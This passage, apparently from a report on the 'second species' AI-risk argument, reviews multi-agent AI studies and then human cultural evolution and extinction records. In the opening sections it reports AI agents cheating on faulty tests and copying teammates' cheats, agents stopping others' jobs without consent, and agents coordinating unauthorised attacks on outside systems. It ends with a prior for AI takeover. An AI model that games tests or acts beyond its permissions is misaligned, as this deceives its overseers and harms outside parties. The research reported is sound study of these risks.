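In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator met one user's specific request about twice as often as the teams did. In the setting with the shared computing budget, many agents in larger teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

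In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better when their agents couldn't message each other but could still read shared patient notes. Clearer instructions about booking raised their success from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator. In the computing task, adding a lead agent that ranked jobs by value also put Claude teams ahead of the coordinator, but only with four or eight users. How well agents work together therefore seems to depend heavily on how people organise them.

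*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares one agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. Everyone on a team had the same assignment, so conflicting users can't explain the teams' failures. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Even a perfect program that treated just enough sepsis patients to reach 95% would cost about $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

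Teams of agents chose less safe programs than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A more capable model therefore doesn't reliably make a safer team, and a good result on one task is little evidence of a good result on another.

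Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves an issue for someone else. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program, tested the whole less often and were less likely to fix the harms they found. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but the link was weaker in the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and give every agent a written safety specification.

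These failures would also make it harder for AI agents to carry out a plan against people. A group whose members leave problems to one another may overlook a flaw in its own plan, and in Crawley and Tanaka's model, many idle agents add little to the joint effort. But if appointing a leader fixes much of the problem, capable agents might eventually appoint one themselves. AI agents have already cooperated in ways their developer didn't intend. *Ecology of AI Agents* describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents created a message board inside the company's systems and used it to share discoveries and coordinate unauthorised attacks on outside systems.

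### How agents copy bad habits

Agents can also start to behave alike without a plan, by copying what they see others do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could pass only by using a trick that its instructions forbade, but it could instead report the fault or submit correct code anyway.

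Seven percent of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had passed went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw one (34%) still went on to cheat.

A third of team members cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and there was nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Agents who copied a teammate's cheat may have taken its acceptance as permission, but the cheat also showed them a method that worked. Both probably mattered, since agents copied accepted cheats more often than rejected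 ones but still copied many rejected ones.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one agent always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents Vaid had placed in the network stayed silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. Cheating didn't carry over when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. It carried over more within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't.

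This differs from cooperation in an ant colony because each agent was copying a way to pass its own test and didn't need to care whether the others succeeded. Thousands of agents could break the same rule this way without sharing a goal. The failure might be widespread, but the agents wouldn't necessarily defend one another or work together once people tried to stop it.

How far a habit spreads also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. Results may differ in other settings, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Copies of a model tend to share weaknesses, so a bad habit might spread through nearly all of a team built on one model. A team that mixed several models would be more likely to include an agent that warned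 the others.

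## How did shared culture and a remade environment let humans dominate?

Copying can spread a bad habit through a group of AI agents, but it is also how people learn most of what keeps them alive. A baker uses wheat that farmers bred over thousands of years, and an oven and a recipe that other people worked out. Anthropologists call this cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. Many animals have culture in the weaker sense of habits they learn from one another, as *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* points out. Chimpanzees in different forests use different tools, for example. But nobody has seen them build up a technique beyond a sequence of three to five tools, according to Migliano and Vinicius's *The origins of human cumulative culture* (2022).

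### Four explanations of human control

Step 1 of the second species argument is that humans dominate because of their cognitive ability. Researchers have proposed at least three other explanations, and each leads us to expect something different.

| Explanation | How it gives humans control | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Individual intelligence | People work out for themselves how to live anywhere and outwit other animals | Clever newcomers cope in unfamiliar places, and people understand why their tools work |
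| Cumulative culture | People inherit solutions that nobody could find alone | Clever newcomers fail where locals live well, and groups that lose their experts lose tools |
| Cooperation among non-relatives | People share food, skills and work far beyond the family | Techniques travel between groups, and people specialise |
| Niche construction | People change the land so that it supports more people | Populations grow faster as they get larger |

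The explanations can all be partly right. Jørgensen, Weinberger and Waring (2024), in *Evolution and sustainability*, suggest that technology, the size of societies and cooperation strengthen one another. Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, review about two dozen hypotheses of human evolution and argue that many only seem to conflict. For instance, one may explain how the body supplies a large brain with energy, and another why a large brain was useful. But the first two explanations in the table conflict over what a clever person can do without help.

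### Learning alone and learning from others

Human brains are about three times as large as those of other great apes. If a larger brain made people better at everything, young children should beat apes at every kind of task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tasks were physical, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or reaching it with a stick. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or solving a problem after watching a person solve it.

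On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both got about 68% of the trials right, and orangutans about 59%. Chimpanzees did better than the children at using the stick and at adding up quantities. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the apes only 33–36%.

The apes had a disadvantage on the social tasks because they always had to read the signals of a human experimenter. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental growth ahead of them, so adult humans may still reason about physical things better than chimpanzees do. The result suggests that the human advantage appears first in learning from others, which children then use to acquire many of their other abilities.

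Explorers have unintentionally tested how well intelligent adults survive without local knowledge. In 1846, ice trapped John Franklin's two British ships at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. The crews brought food for three years and an extensive library. They had about two years to learn to live off the land, but they all died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from their food tins. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived in the area for almost a thousand years.

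In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that the sailors were as intelligent as the Netsilik and died because they didn't know what the Netsilik knew. To catch a seal in winter, a hunter had to find one of its breathing holes under the snow, lay a bit of down over the opening, and wait in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. He then struck with a harpoon whose head came off in the seal but stayed tied to a line. In 1903, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen came to the same island and asked the Netsilik to teach him. He and his crew survived two winters there.

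Barrett and Armstrong (2023), in *Climate change adaptation and the back of the invisible hand*, call stories like this a "popular trope" and object that they make culture seem to save lives reliably. The stories are also weak as experiments. In this one, Amundsen had six men to feed, while Franklin had more than a hundred on an island where even the Netsilik lived in small groups.

A better case is the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, because the people and the place stayed the same. In the 1820s, an epidemic killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members. The survivors remembered kayaks, fishing spears and bows but couldn't make them. They went without for about 40 years, although fish were plentiful in nearby streams, and their numbers fell. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population grew again.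 The recovery may partly have been a rebound from the epidemic, but intelligent people probably wouldn't have spent 40 years without useful tools if they could have reinvented them.

People also follow useful practices without knowing why they work. Pregnant women in Fiji avoid certain fish, which lowers their risk of poisoning, but they gave quite different answers when researchers asked why. In experiments with puzzle boxes, children copy every step an adult shows them, including pointless ones, while chimpanzees mostly skip those and get the reward more efficiently. Copying every step is a poor way to open a simple box, but it works much better for making something like a composite bow, because even the maker may not know which details matter.

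Copying by itself doesn't make a population better off, though. Suppose working out which plants are safe takes effort and copying a neighbour takes none. While copiers are rare, they do better than people who learn for themselves, so copying spreads. But conditions change, and as more people copy other copiers, more of what they learn is out of date. In the models that Boyd and colleagues describe, copying spreads until copiers do no better than people who learn for themselves, and the population then does no better on average than one in which nobody copies.

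Culture raises the average only if people copy selectively. They can learn for themselves when that is easy and copy when it is hard, or copy whoever is most successful. They can also start from a good design and make small improvements, which is much easier than inventing the whole design.

### Bands linked in wide networks

If culture depends on many people learning from one another, we might expect larger populations to have more of it, because they contain more inventors and are less likely to lose a technique when one expert dies. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that, among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones.

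Among hunter-gatherers, the link is much weaker. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) quotes a review in which more than two-thirds of the tests did not support it. Surveys found that the risk of running short of food predicted the complexity of a group's tools better than population density did.

Boyd and colleagues cite Tasmania as a place where tools became simpler after the sea cut it off from mainland Australia, but this is disputed. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) cites a later review which points out that Tasmanians lost some simple bone tools but made more complex things, including canoes. The same paper reports an experiment in which people designed paper planes after seeing earlier participants' designs. Planes flew further over successive generations of participants when each person saw one earlier design, but not when they saw two or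 four, possibly because there was too much to remember. Even with one design, planes improved only about as much as when people practised alone. The experiment may be weak evidence about kayaks, because one person can improve a paper plane by trial and error.

Migliano and Vinicius put more weight on how people are connected than on how many there are. Hunter-gatherer families move camp every 16 days on average and often live among people they aren't related to. They also have little hierarchy, so a young person can sit close to a skilled adult and watch. A male chimpanzee may see about 20 other adult males use tools in his lifetime, while a male hunter-gatherer may see more than 300.

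Migliano and Vinicius argue that this way of life lets knowledge build up in three ways. Bands that live apart develop different techniques. Visitors carry those techniques between bands, and someone may combine two of them, as people did when they started using smoke along with tools to collect honey. As knowledge grows, nobody can master all of it, and people come to depend on specialists. Members of one BaYaka population in the Congo collectively knew 32 medicinal plants, but no individual knew them all.

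Simulations also suggest that a population can be too well connected. If everyone learns from everyone else, they all adopt the same techniques and have little left to combine. Loosely linked bands avoid this problem, and they also avoid the loss of knowledge that small groups suffer when they are too isolated.

This account relies heavily on studies of present-day hunter-gatherers, whose lives may differ from those of people 100,000 years ago. Some evidence is older, such as ostrich-eggshell beads that people exchanged over long distances 33,000 years ago. Cooperation among non-relatives isn't enough by itself to produce shared culture, since ants in supercolonies cooperate this way without teaching one another anything like a craft.

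Migliano and Vinicius suggest that *Homo sapiens* may have outlasted the Neanderthals because of better networks rather than greater individual intelligence. A model in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025) fits this idea. It reproduces the Neanderthals' larger brains if they spent 80% of their problem-solving effort working alone, compared with 60% for *Homo sapiens*. But the percentages come from fitting the model to brain and body sizes, and there are few data to check them against.

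### Changing the environment without a plan

Organisms also change the places they live in, and these changes affect which of them survive. Biologists call this niche construction. Barrett and Armstrong quote a definition in which organisms "define, partly create, and partly destroy their own niches".

A beaver dam turns a stream into a pond, where predators can't easily reach the beavers' lodge. Frogs and ducks move in, and some of the trees along the bank drown. Young beavers grow up in a pond their parents made, much as termites inherit a mound and add to it. After some years, the beavers may have to leave because they have eaten the best trees within reach or the pond has filled with silt.

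Before humans existed, the largest changes that living things made to the planet required no intelligence. Cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, give off oxygen as waste. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen began to build up in the air, where it poisoned many other microbes and eventually made animal life possible. It may also have destroyed much of the methane that kept the planet warm. Some geologists think this set off an ice age that froze over most of the oceans, which would have been disastrous for the cyanobacteria too.

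Cyanobacteria changed the air more than humans have, but they didn't control the result, since they couldn't choose how much oxygen there would be or which species it would kill. Beavers come a little closer to control because their dams raise the water to a level that suits them. Humans change their methods faster than either. Beavers build much the same kind of dam as their distant ancestors did, while people have gone from ditches to concrete dams in a few thousand years.

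### The loop between people and land

Ellis, Magliocca and colleagues (2017), in *Evolving the Anthropocene*, combine culture, cooperation and niche construction in a single feedback loop:

1. A society adopts a way of getting more food from its land, such as irrigation.
2. The extra food supports more people and frees some of them from farming.
3. The larger society can support specialists, such as toolmakers, plant breeders and traders, as well as officials who store and tax grain.
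4. These people invent and organise larger projects, which raise the food supply again.

Hunting and gathering could support at most about a dozen people per square kilometre, even in the richest places, while intensive farming can support thousands. People kept raising their own carrying capacity, which is K in the logistic equation.

How far such a loop goes depends on how much each round adds. Suppose a new canal feeds 100 more people. If their work adds enough food for another 50, whose work feeds another 25, and so on, the population grows by 200 in total and stops. If every 100 extra people instead add enough food for 110 more, growth speeds up until something else runs short.

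*Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* (Waring, Wood and Szathmáry, 2024) describes a similar loop but emphasises competition between groups. In this account, groups with better shared methods of using the environment grow and spread, so each round favours larger groups that use more resources. The paper gives population estimates for each stage, from which we can calculate the population's average doubling time.

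| Stage | Began | World population at the start | Largest city | Average doubling time until the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global expansion | 70,000 years ago | 2 million | None | about 53,000 years |
| Agricultural revolution | 10,000 years ago | 4.4 million | 1,000 | about 1,250 years |
| Industrial revolution | 220 years ago | 990 million | 1 million | about 73 years |
| Present | Now | 8 billion | 25 million | Unknown |

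The early numbers are rough, but the difference between 53,000 years and 73 years is far too large to be an estimation error. For most of this period, human population growth per head rose as the population got larger, whereas in the logistic equation it falls. *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* (2024) found that growth rates within prehistoric societies also rose with their size, as they did in Western countries during the Industrial Revolution.

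This fits the loop but doesn't prove it. Larger societies nearly always have more complex organisation and more intensive farming too, so Ellis and colleagues accept that archaeology alone can't show which causes which. People may also have known about a more laborious way of farming for a long time and adopted it only when they had more people to feed. Ellis and colleagues propose to test the loop with simulations in which they can switch off one part at a time.

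Like beavers, people can damage what they have built. Ploughing wears out the soil, so farmers have to add manure or find some other remedy. Dorninger, Menéndez and Caniglia (2024), in *Social-ecological niche construction for sustainability*, argue that industrial societies have postponed natural limits, but not escaped them, by burning fossil fuels and importing food and materials. Rules to limit damage also tend to come late. In whaling, an example from Waring and colleagues, ships could hunt across the oceans long before treaties limited the catch.

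### Why control came long after large brains

Human ancestors' brains began to grow about two million years ago and roughly doubled in size, according to Ben-Dor and Barkai. *The wooden artifacts from Schöningen’s Spear Horizon* dates the end of the last growth phase to around 200,000 years ago. Brains have shrunk somewhat since the end of the last ice age, so the human population grew from a few million to eight billion without any increase in brain size.

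Stone tools suggest when culture began to accumulate. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) describes how researchers counted the steps needed to make them.

| Period | Steps needed to make a stone tool |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1 to 6 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

By these counts, tools clearly exceeded the baseline for what is possible without cumulative culture only after about 600,000 years ago. Even then, people took more than half a million years to start farming. In that time they hunted large animals and probably drove some to extinction, but they had far less control over them than a farmer has over a herd.

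Cumulative culture explains this delay better than individual intelligence does, because knowledge takes time to build up and a feedback loop is slow at first. Climate may also have contributed. Jørgensen and colleagues note that many scholars think complex societies became possible only in the unusually stable climate since the last ice age. If so, people may have been ready to farm much earlier but lacked a stable enough climate.

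A defender of the intelligence premise can reply that culture depends on cognition. Chimpanzees have had as much time as humans to accumulate knowledge but haven't done so. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* cites experiments suggesting that people can't learn to make some of this period's stone tools just by watching. A beginner probably needs a teacher to learn how to glue a stone point to a shaft, and the teacher has to understand what the beginner doesn't know.

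Migliano and Vinicius argue the reverse, that people became so good at learning and teaching because they already lived in groups where those skills were useful. They suggest that chimpanzees copy poorly mainly because subordinates can't safely watch dominant animals up close. As evidence, they point out that young chimpanzees do imitate actions when the adults are tolerant. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) describes influences in both directions. Tools gave an advantage to individuals who could use them well, whose descendants could then make better tools. With so few fossils available, it is often impossible to tell which change came first.

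The reply shows that intelligence was necessary, but not that it was sufficient. A more accurate step 1 would be that humans dominate because they were intelligent enough to accumulate knowledge together and did so for a very long time. This weakens step 2 for a new "species" that is clever but has to start from nothing, though it is much less reassuring about one that can start with everything humans have already learned.

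### What AI systems inherit from people

Developers train AI models on a large part of the human written record. A model can learn within months what people took thousands of years to find out, so the long delay before humans became dominant is a poor guide to how long AI systems would need.

Models inherit only part of what people know. Franklin's library didn't save his crew, because the knowledge they needed was held by the Netsilik and wasn't in the books. Anthropologists have since written much of it down, and a model can now explain how to make waterproof boots from caribou skin, but that doesn't mean it can sew them. Much of what keeps a chip factory or a power grid running is also practical skill that workers learn from one another and never write down. Models also inherit people's mistakes, since the text they learn from contains them.

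AI systems have a clear advantage in passing on what they know. Every child has to learn to read from scratch, but a developer that has trained a model to do something new can load the updated weights onto every chip it controls. An epidemic like the one in Greenland couldn't erase the skill as long as somebody kept a copy of the weights. But when all instances of a model know the same things, they resemble the simulated populations in which everyone had learned from everyone and little variety was left to combine. Competing AI lineages may supply some of that variety.

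### What AI systems accumulate among themselves

To have a culture of their own, beyond the human culture they inherit, AI systems would have to accumulate knowledge among themselves. One system would have to discover something that isn't in the human record, and others would have to learn it and build on it. There is evidence for each of these steps, though people arranged most of the cases.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model trained to solve problems by trial and error, without human examples of how to reason. During training, the model's score on an American mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 71%. R1-Zero still built on knowledge inherited from humans, because it started from a model that had already learned from an enormous amount of text.

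DeepSeek also compared two ways of training a smaller model. Like the sailors on King William Island, the model did much better with a teacher. It reached 47% on the same competition by practising on its own, and 73% by learning from the output of DeepSeek's larger model, R1.

Models can pass on traits that nobody meant to teach. Later in 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they trained a copy of the original model on those lists, the copy came to prefer owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had started from different weights. AI systems may therefore pass some traits only to models that started from the same weights, and people may not be able to see those traits in the training data.

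Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, comes closer to a feedback loop. It uses the company's Gemini models to write and test programs, and it found a faster way to do a calculation that Google uses to train Gemini, which cut training time by 1%. AI systems have since taken on a growing share of the research at the companies that develop them, so each round of improvement probably adds more now. Progress will keep accelerating only if each improvement leads to another at least as large, and further improvements may get harder to find.

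Groups of agents have begun to develop shared knowledge without a developer planning it, as OpenAI's agents did with their message board. But a tradition has to outlast the task that produced it, and the cheating in Vaid's networks didn't carry over to a second problem. Many agents keep nothing after their task ends unless someone gives them a place to store notes or uses their work to train the next model.

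For now, people decide most of what AI systems retain, because developers choose which outputs go into the next round of training. Companies also do most of the niche construction, by building data centres and redesigning software so that agents can use it. People and AI systems share the culture that is accumulating fastest. Engineers adopt a model's method because it works, and later models learn from the result. People have long relied on practices they didn't understand, such as the Fijian women's food taboos, but those practices had generations to prove safe, while a new method from an AI system can be in use around the world within days.

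## What happened to species that met a new dominant one?

People drove other species to extinction long before they farmed. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, many of the largest land animals died out, including mammoths, giant ground sloths and *Diprotodon*, a relative of the wombat that weighed over a tonne. These extinctions are the best record of what happens to other species when a new dominant one arrives, and some writers on AI risk have used them to estimate humanity's chances of surviving AI.

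### Large mammals after people arrived

Our World in Data's *Did humans cause the Quaternary megafauna extinction?* (2022) gives the share of large-mammal genera that each continent lost. A genus is a group of closely related species, and large mammals are those heavier than 44 kg.

| Continent | Large-mammal genera lost | When modern humans arrived (years ago) | When most losses came (years ago) |
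|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 21% (10 of 48) | They evolved there | Spread over a longer period |
| Eurasia | 35% (9 of 26) | 48,000–40,000 in Europe | 48,000–23,000 and 14,000–10,000 |
| North America | 72% (34 of 47) | 20,000–12,000 | 13,500–11,500 |
| South America | 83% (50 of 60) | 16,000–8,000 | 12,000–8,000 |
| Australia | 88% (14 of 16) | 65,000–44,000 | 50,000–40,000 |

Some of these animals survived elsewhere. Horses, for example, died out in the Americas but not in Eurasia. The largest species did worst. Only 11 of 57 plant-eating species that weighed a tonne or more survived to the year 1000, according to *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024). Very few mammals under 10 kg died out.

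The main rival explanation is climate, which was also changing during many of these extinctions. Svenning and colleagues conclude that people were the main cause and climate had little influence. Large mammals had survived many earlier ice ages that were about as severe. Losses were heavy even where the climate stayed fairly stable, as in California and southern Australia. Mastodons, relatives of the elephant, were maturing earlier during their last thousand years, which suggests they had enough to eat.

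Other researchers are less sure. Cardini (2025), in *Destructive by nature?*, points to two recent studies with sophisticated models, one of which attributes the extinctions to climate and the other to people. Hatfield, Allen and colleagues, in *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?*, think people contributed significantly but consider the relative roles of climate, hunting and changes to the land unsettled.

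Physical evidence of hunting is much better in some places than in others. Prates, Medina and Perez (2025), in *Extinct megafauna dominated human subsistence in southern South America*, examined animal bones from early human sites. Archaeology's *What Happened to South America's Megafauna?* reports that large mammals made up more than 80% of the bones at 15 of these sites. According to McMaster University's *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere, researchers find* (2026), early people hunted mainly the largest animals from Alaska to South America.

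In Australia, the best-known evidence of hunting was a cut in the leg bone of an extinct kangaroo, which the palaeontologist Michael Archer and his team had attributed to butchery. Archer, Akerman and colleagues later scanned the bone and concluded in *Australia's First Peoples* (2025) that somebody probably made the cut after the bone had fossilised, perhaps while collecting it. This removes a piece of evidence for hunting but isn't strong evidence against it, because few sites of any kind survive from that time.

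People were probably the main cause worldwide, though climate may have contributed in some regions. Cardini also points out that people's role would still be decisive if a changing climate weakened the animals and hunting then kept them from recovering as they had before.

### Why slow breeders were vulnerable

Earlier evidence on introduced species suggested that fast breeding gives a newcomer only a modest advantage. Fast breeding matters more to a species losing many of its members. If a mammoth population can replace losses of up to 3% a year and hunters kill 4%, it shrinks by about 1% a year, and 10,000 mammoths become about 66 after five centuries. A smaller animal that can grow in number by 20% a year easily survives the same rate of hunting.

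This may help explain why the guanaco, a relative of the camel, survived in South America. *Late Pleistocene South American megafaunal extinctions associated with rise of Fishtail points* calls its survival a puzzle because it was probably the species that people hunted most. The guanaco may also have survived partly because people relied on it mainly after the larger animals had gone, as the bones that Prates and colleagues studied suggest.

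People were also more dangerous because they could switch prey. A predator that eats only mammoths starves when they become rare, which gives the remaining mammoths a chance to recover. People could live on guanacos and still kill any large animal they came across.

None of this required a plan. If the number of mammoths fell by 1% a year, there would be about a quarter fewer after 30 years, and a hunter might assume that the others had moved away.

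### Why Africa lost less

The most common explanation for Africa's lighter losses is that its animals had lived alongside human ancestors for millions of years and adapted as hunting slowly improved. Animals in Australia and the Americas had no chance to adapt before skilled hunters arrived. Svenning and colleagues find this plausible but say it is unclear how the African animals adapted. Animals that people hunt today often become smaller and breed earlier or more, so African animals may have changed in similar ways.

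Another possible explanation is that Africa's most vulnerable species had already died out. Giant tortoises, which are slow and easy to catch, disappeared from Africa earlier than from other continents. *Disruption of trait-environment relationships in African megafauna occurred in the middle Pleistocene* places the start of Africa's large-mammal losses several million years ago. Faurby and colleagues link hominins to extinctions of large carnivores in East Africa, which also happened long before the period in the table. If hominins caused many of these early losses, the 21% figure understates their effect on Africa.

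Africa may also have had fewer people because parasites there had evolved alongside humans and caused more disease. For a species that meets a new competitor now, adaptation would help only if the species had enough time, and the earlier loss of vulnerable species wouldn't help at all.

### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into their territory. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours and were capable hunters of large animals. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) sorts the explanations for their disappearance into four groups that can overlap: competition, small population size, environmental change, and interbreeding.

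*Living on the edge* describes competition for food as the most widely accepted explanation for the Neanderthals' extinction. Modern humans may have had better tools, a broader diet or larger social networks, though some prehistorians dispute that they were superior. Because the two groups ate much the same food, even a slight advantage might have been enough for modern humans to outcompete Neanderthals.

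Neanderthals might have died out because their populations were small, even without competition from modern humans. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, simulated Neanderthal populations of 50 to 5,000 people over 10,000 years without modern humans. They based birth and death rates on data from recent hunter-gatherers. Inbreeding alone endangered only the populations of 50.

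The Allee effect was more dangerous. A simulated population of 1,000 died out in all ten runs if problems such as finding a mate lengthened the average gap between births from three years to four. This is a small change, since gaps among hunter-gatherers today range from 2.3 to 5.4 years. Nobody has measured how strong the Allee effect was in Neanderthals, so the simulations show only that it could have been enough to eliminate them.

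Small numbers also don't explain why Neanderthals died out when they did. By the genetic estimates that Vaesen and colleagues cite, the population had already been small for more than 300,000 years. The researchers suggest that modern humans may have contributed to the extinction by dividing Neanderthals into smaller, more isolated groups, without necessarily taking their food.

Inbreeding may have mattered more than it did in the simulations, which assumed that Neanderthals carried no more harmful mutations than people do today. Vaesen and colleagues cite an estimate that inbreeding made Neanderthals at least 40% less fit than modern humans. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* finds signs of inbreeding in the bones of one family.

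Climate looks less convincing as the only cause. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (2025) finds that the area suitable for Neanderthals stayed stable or grew while their numbers fell. A later cold spell could still have harmed them, as could conditions that worsened only where isolated groups lived.

Neanderthals also had children with modern humans, and many people alive today carry some Neanderthal DNA. Amadei and colleagues show mathematically that repeated small migrations from a much larger population could have replaced nearly all Neanderthal genes within 10,000 to 30,000 years, even if neither group had an advantage. As a rough illustration, if newcomers replaced 1% of a group's genes in each generation, only about 2% of the original genes would remain after 400 generations, or roughly 10,000 years.

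Neanderthals and modern humans interbred, but interbreeding probably doesn't account for the Neanderthals' whole disappearance. If it had been the main cause, the last Neanderthals should have had many modern human ancestors. Geneticists haven't found recent modern human ancestry in the Neanderthals they have sequenced from that period, though they have sequenced only a few.

We don't know which combination of causes drove the Neanderthals extinct, but several of the possible causes could work without a large difference in intelligence. People therefore can't assume they would be safe from AI systems only slightly more capable than themselves. The Neanderthals' extinction is also only weak evidence that intelligence decides which species survives, since population size or social networks may have mattered more.

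### Island birds and new predators

Birds on remote islands had often lost the ability to fly because they had few predators to escape. When people settled the Pacific islands over the past 3,500 years, about 1,000 bird species died out, according to Hatfield and colleagues. People hunted the birds and cleared their forests, and rats that arrived with the settlers ate eggs and chicks. Worldwide, about 12% of bird species have died out in the past 130,000 years, most of them on islands.

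These rats had very little control over other species, but they could still help eliminate birds that had no defence against them. Hatfield and colleagues cite an estimate that introduced species contributed to a third of recorded animal extinctions and a quarter of recorded plant extinctions. People often introduced the damaging species without intending harm.

Dingoes may have had a similar effect in Australia after people introduced them. The thylacine (a striped marsupial predator), the Tasmanian devil and a flightless bird called the native-hen all disappeared from the mainland at about that time. All three survived in Tasmania, which dingoes never reached. This fits the pattern on other islands, where isolation protected species until a new predator arrived, but the timing doesn't prove that dingoes were the cause.

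### Which species gained from humans?

Some species have done very well since humans became dominant. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out, but its domesticated descendants now outweigh humanity. Dogs have also done well, although people drove their ancestors, wolves, out of much of Europe. Rats have spread around the world with people.

| Species | What happened as humans spread | What probably mattered |
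|---|---|---|
| Mammoths and ground sloths | Died out | They bred slowly and provided a lot of meat |
| Flightless island birds | Many species died out | They had no defence against hunters or rats |
| African elephants | Survived, but declined | Their ancestors had long lived alongside hominins |
| Cattle and dogs | Became very numerous | People found them useful and bred them |
| Rats | Spread around the world | They breed fast and live on people's food and waste |

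Intelligence gave the threatened species only limited protection. Dembitzer and colleagues found that the survivors tended to have larger brains for their size, but elephants and great apes, which are among the most intelligent animals, are in decline.

People's attitudes toward an animal can matter as much as any of its traits. Since the 1960s, Europe's population of European bison has grown by more than 16,000% and its wolf population by more than 1,800%, although wolves didn't become better at competing with people in that time. Svenning and colleagues attribute such recoveries to greater tolerance of large animals.

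### Turning the record into a probability

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), tries to use cases like these to set a prior, the probability to start from before considering the details of AI. He treats the arrival of superhuman AI as one example of a much more intelligent species appearing among existing ones, and asks what share of the existing species such a newcomer eliminates.

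He starts from an estimate that about 50% of large-mammal species died out after humans arrived. But humans are only one intelligent species, and he knows of no extinctions that other living primates have caused. He therefore also divides the human figure by the number of species that might count as intelligent newcomers.

| Species that count as intelligent newcomers | Calculation | Average share of large-mammal species lost |
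|---|---|---|
| Humans only | None | 50% |
| Great apes, including humans | 50% ÷ 8 | 6.25% |
| All primates | 50% ÷ 450 | 0.11% |

Freitas-Groff combines these figures with others, such as projected mammal extinctions over the next century and the effect of introduced mammals on island birds. To convert thousands of years of human history into 50 years of AI, he gives some weight to the possibility that AI would change the world no faster than a biological species, and some to the possibility that the pace of change would depend on how much computation AI performs.

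| What he estimates for the first 50 years | Arithmetic average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| Share of species that die out | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Share of resources that the newcomer takes | 5.99% | 0.0141% |

A more detailed section of the same document gives 8.24% and 0.907% for extinction. Freitas-Groff considers other comparisons, including past inventions and defective products. His prior for human extinction from AI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines the comparisons.

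The two averages differ so much because very small estimates lower a geometric average much more than an arithmetic one. If we give equal weight to 50%, 6.25% and 0.11%, the arithmetic average is about 19%, and the geometric average, which Freitas-Groff calculates from odds, is about 4%. We can't determine from the record of extinctions which kind of average to use.

### Problems with the calculation

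The result changes by a factor of 450 depending on which species are counted. That choice depends on how intelligence relates to power, which is the question the calculation was supposed to help answer. If a species gains control only above some threshold of intelligence, humans are the only relevant case and there is no reason to divide. Other primates should count too if power increases gradually with intelligence. Dividing by eight treats AI as no more likely to resemble a human than an orangutan, although the second species argument is about AI that is more capable than humans.

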